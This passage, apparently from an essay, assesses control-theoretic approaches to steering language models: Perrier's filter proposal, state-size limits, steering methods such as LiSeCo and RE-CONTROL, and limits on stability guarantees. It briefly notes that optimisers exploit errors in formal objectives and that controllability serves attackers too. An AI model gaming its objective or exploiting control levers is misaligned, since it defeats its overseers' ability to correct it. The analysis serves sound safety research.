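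This reply is convincing for control but less so for guarantees. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without simulating its air currents, and OpenAI's adaptive KL controller adjusted a language model's training without a model of the network. Both measure the quantity they regulate. A guarantee also needs a limit on the error in the model used to design the controller, and Doyle's counterexample shows that an optimal controller may tolerate almost no error. Nobody has established such a limit for a language model's behaviour on untested inputs.

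The size of the state is also a practical obstacle. For a model with a billion weights, the covariance matrix in Perrier's filter has $10^{18}$ entries, which would take about two million terabytes to store at two bytes each. A controller can instead work with a few summary variables, as activation steering does, but then it can't detect changes that those variables don't reflect.

Another objection is that formal control needs a precise objective, and systems that optimise a formal statement of human values tend to exploit its errors. Perrier answers that this problem affects every method based on optimisation, and that worst-case methods can allow for it. The first point is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer control theory. As for the second, worst-case methods work only for errors that the designer has included in the set of possible objectives. Optimising for the worst case over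 known errors doesn't protect against a harm that no measurement or rating reflects.

Many practitioners prefer to learn from experiments, human feedback and gradual release. Perrier doesn't reject this approach. Here he makes the more modest suggestion that formal methods can guide the development of rule-of-thumb controls, which developers then test by experiment, or put bounds on uncertainty when no perfect model is available. The calculation for his example supports this, because developers can use it to identify, before training a model, what they can't learn from a single score. He also sees research on the internal workings of networks as complementary, since it could supply the state variables and measurements that a controller needs.

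### Guarantees available in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Nosrati and colleagues describe research connecting control theory and language models as fragmented and lacking a unified framework. One of their aims for future work is to make language models as trustworthy and robust as electromechanical systems. They also describe RLHF as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. In the usual procedure, however, this loop stops when training ends, so it can't respond to what the released model does until developers collect new feedback and train again.

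The guarantees that researchers have proved so far are much narrower than the ones Perrier wants. Nguyen and colleagues review several earlier approaches:

- **Linear semantic control** (LiSeCo), a method from 2024, moves the activations into a region considered safe before the model writes each token. If a linear classifier gives the activations a toxicity score of 0.7 and the limit is 0.5, the controller makes the smallest change that brings the score down to 0.5. This guarantees the score at that step, provided that the linear description is accurate. It doesn't cover the effect over a long text.
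- **RE-CONTROL**, also from 2024, learns a value function on the model's activations and follows its gradient while the model writes. Its success depends on how accurate the value function is, and a series of local improvements may not produce a good answer overall.
- **Prompting as optimal control** treats each prompt in a conversation as a control input. This gives different prompting strategies a common description, but no proof of stability or convergence.

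The controllability theorems of Soatto and colleagues are more general, but the controllability they describe is as useful to an attacker as to a developer.

Nosrati and colleagues see another opportunity in structured state-space models, a family of networks that includes Mamba. The layers of these models use the same kind of state equations as control engineering, so researchers can analyse controllability, observability and stability inside the network. A stability proof can guarantee that bounded inputs lead to bounded outputs. Keeping the temperature within bounds is most of what the occupants of a heated room need, but a language model's bounded outputs are the numbers from which it calculates token probabilities, and these can stay within bounds whether the answer is true or false.
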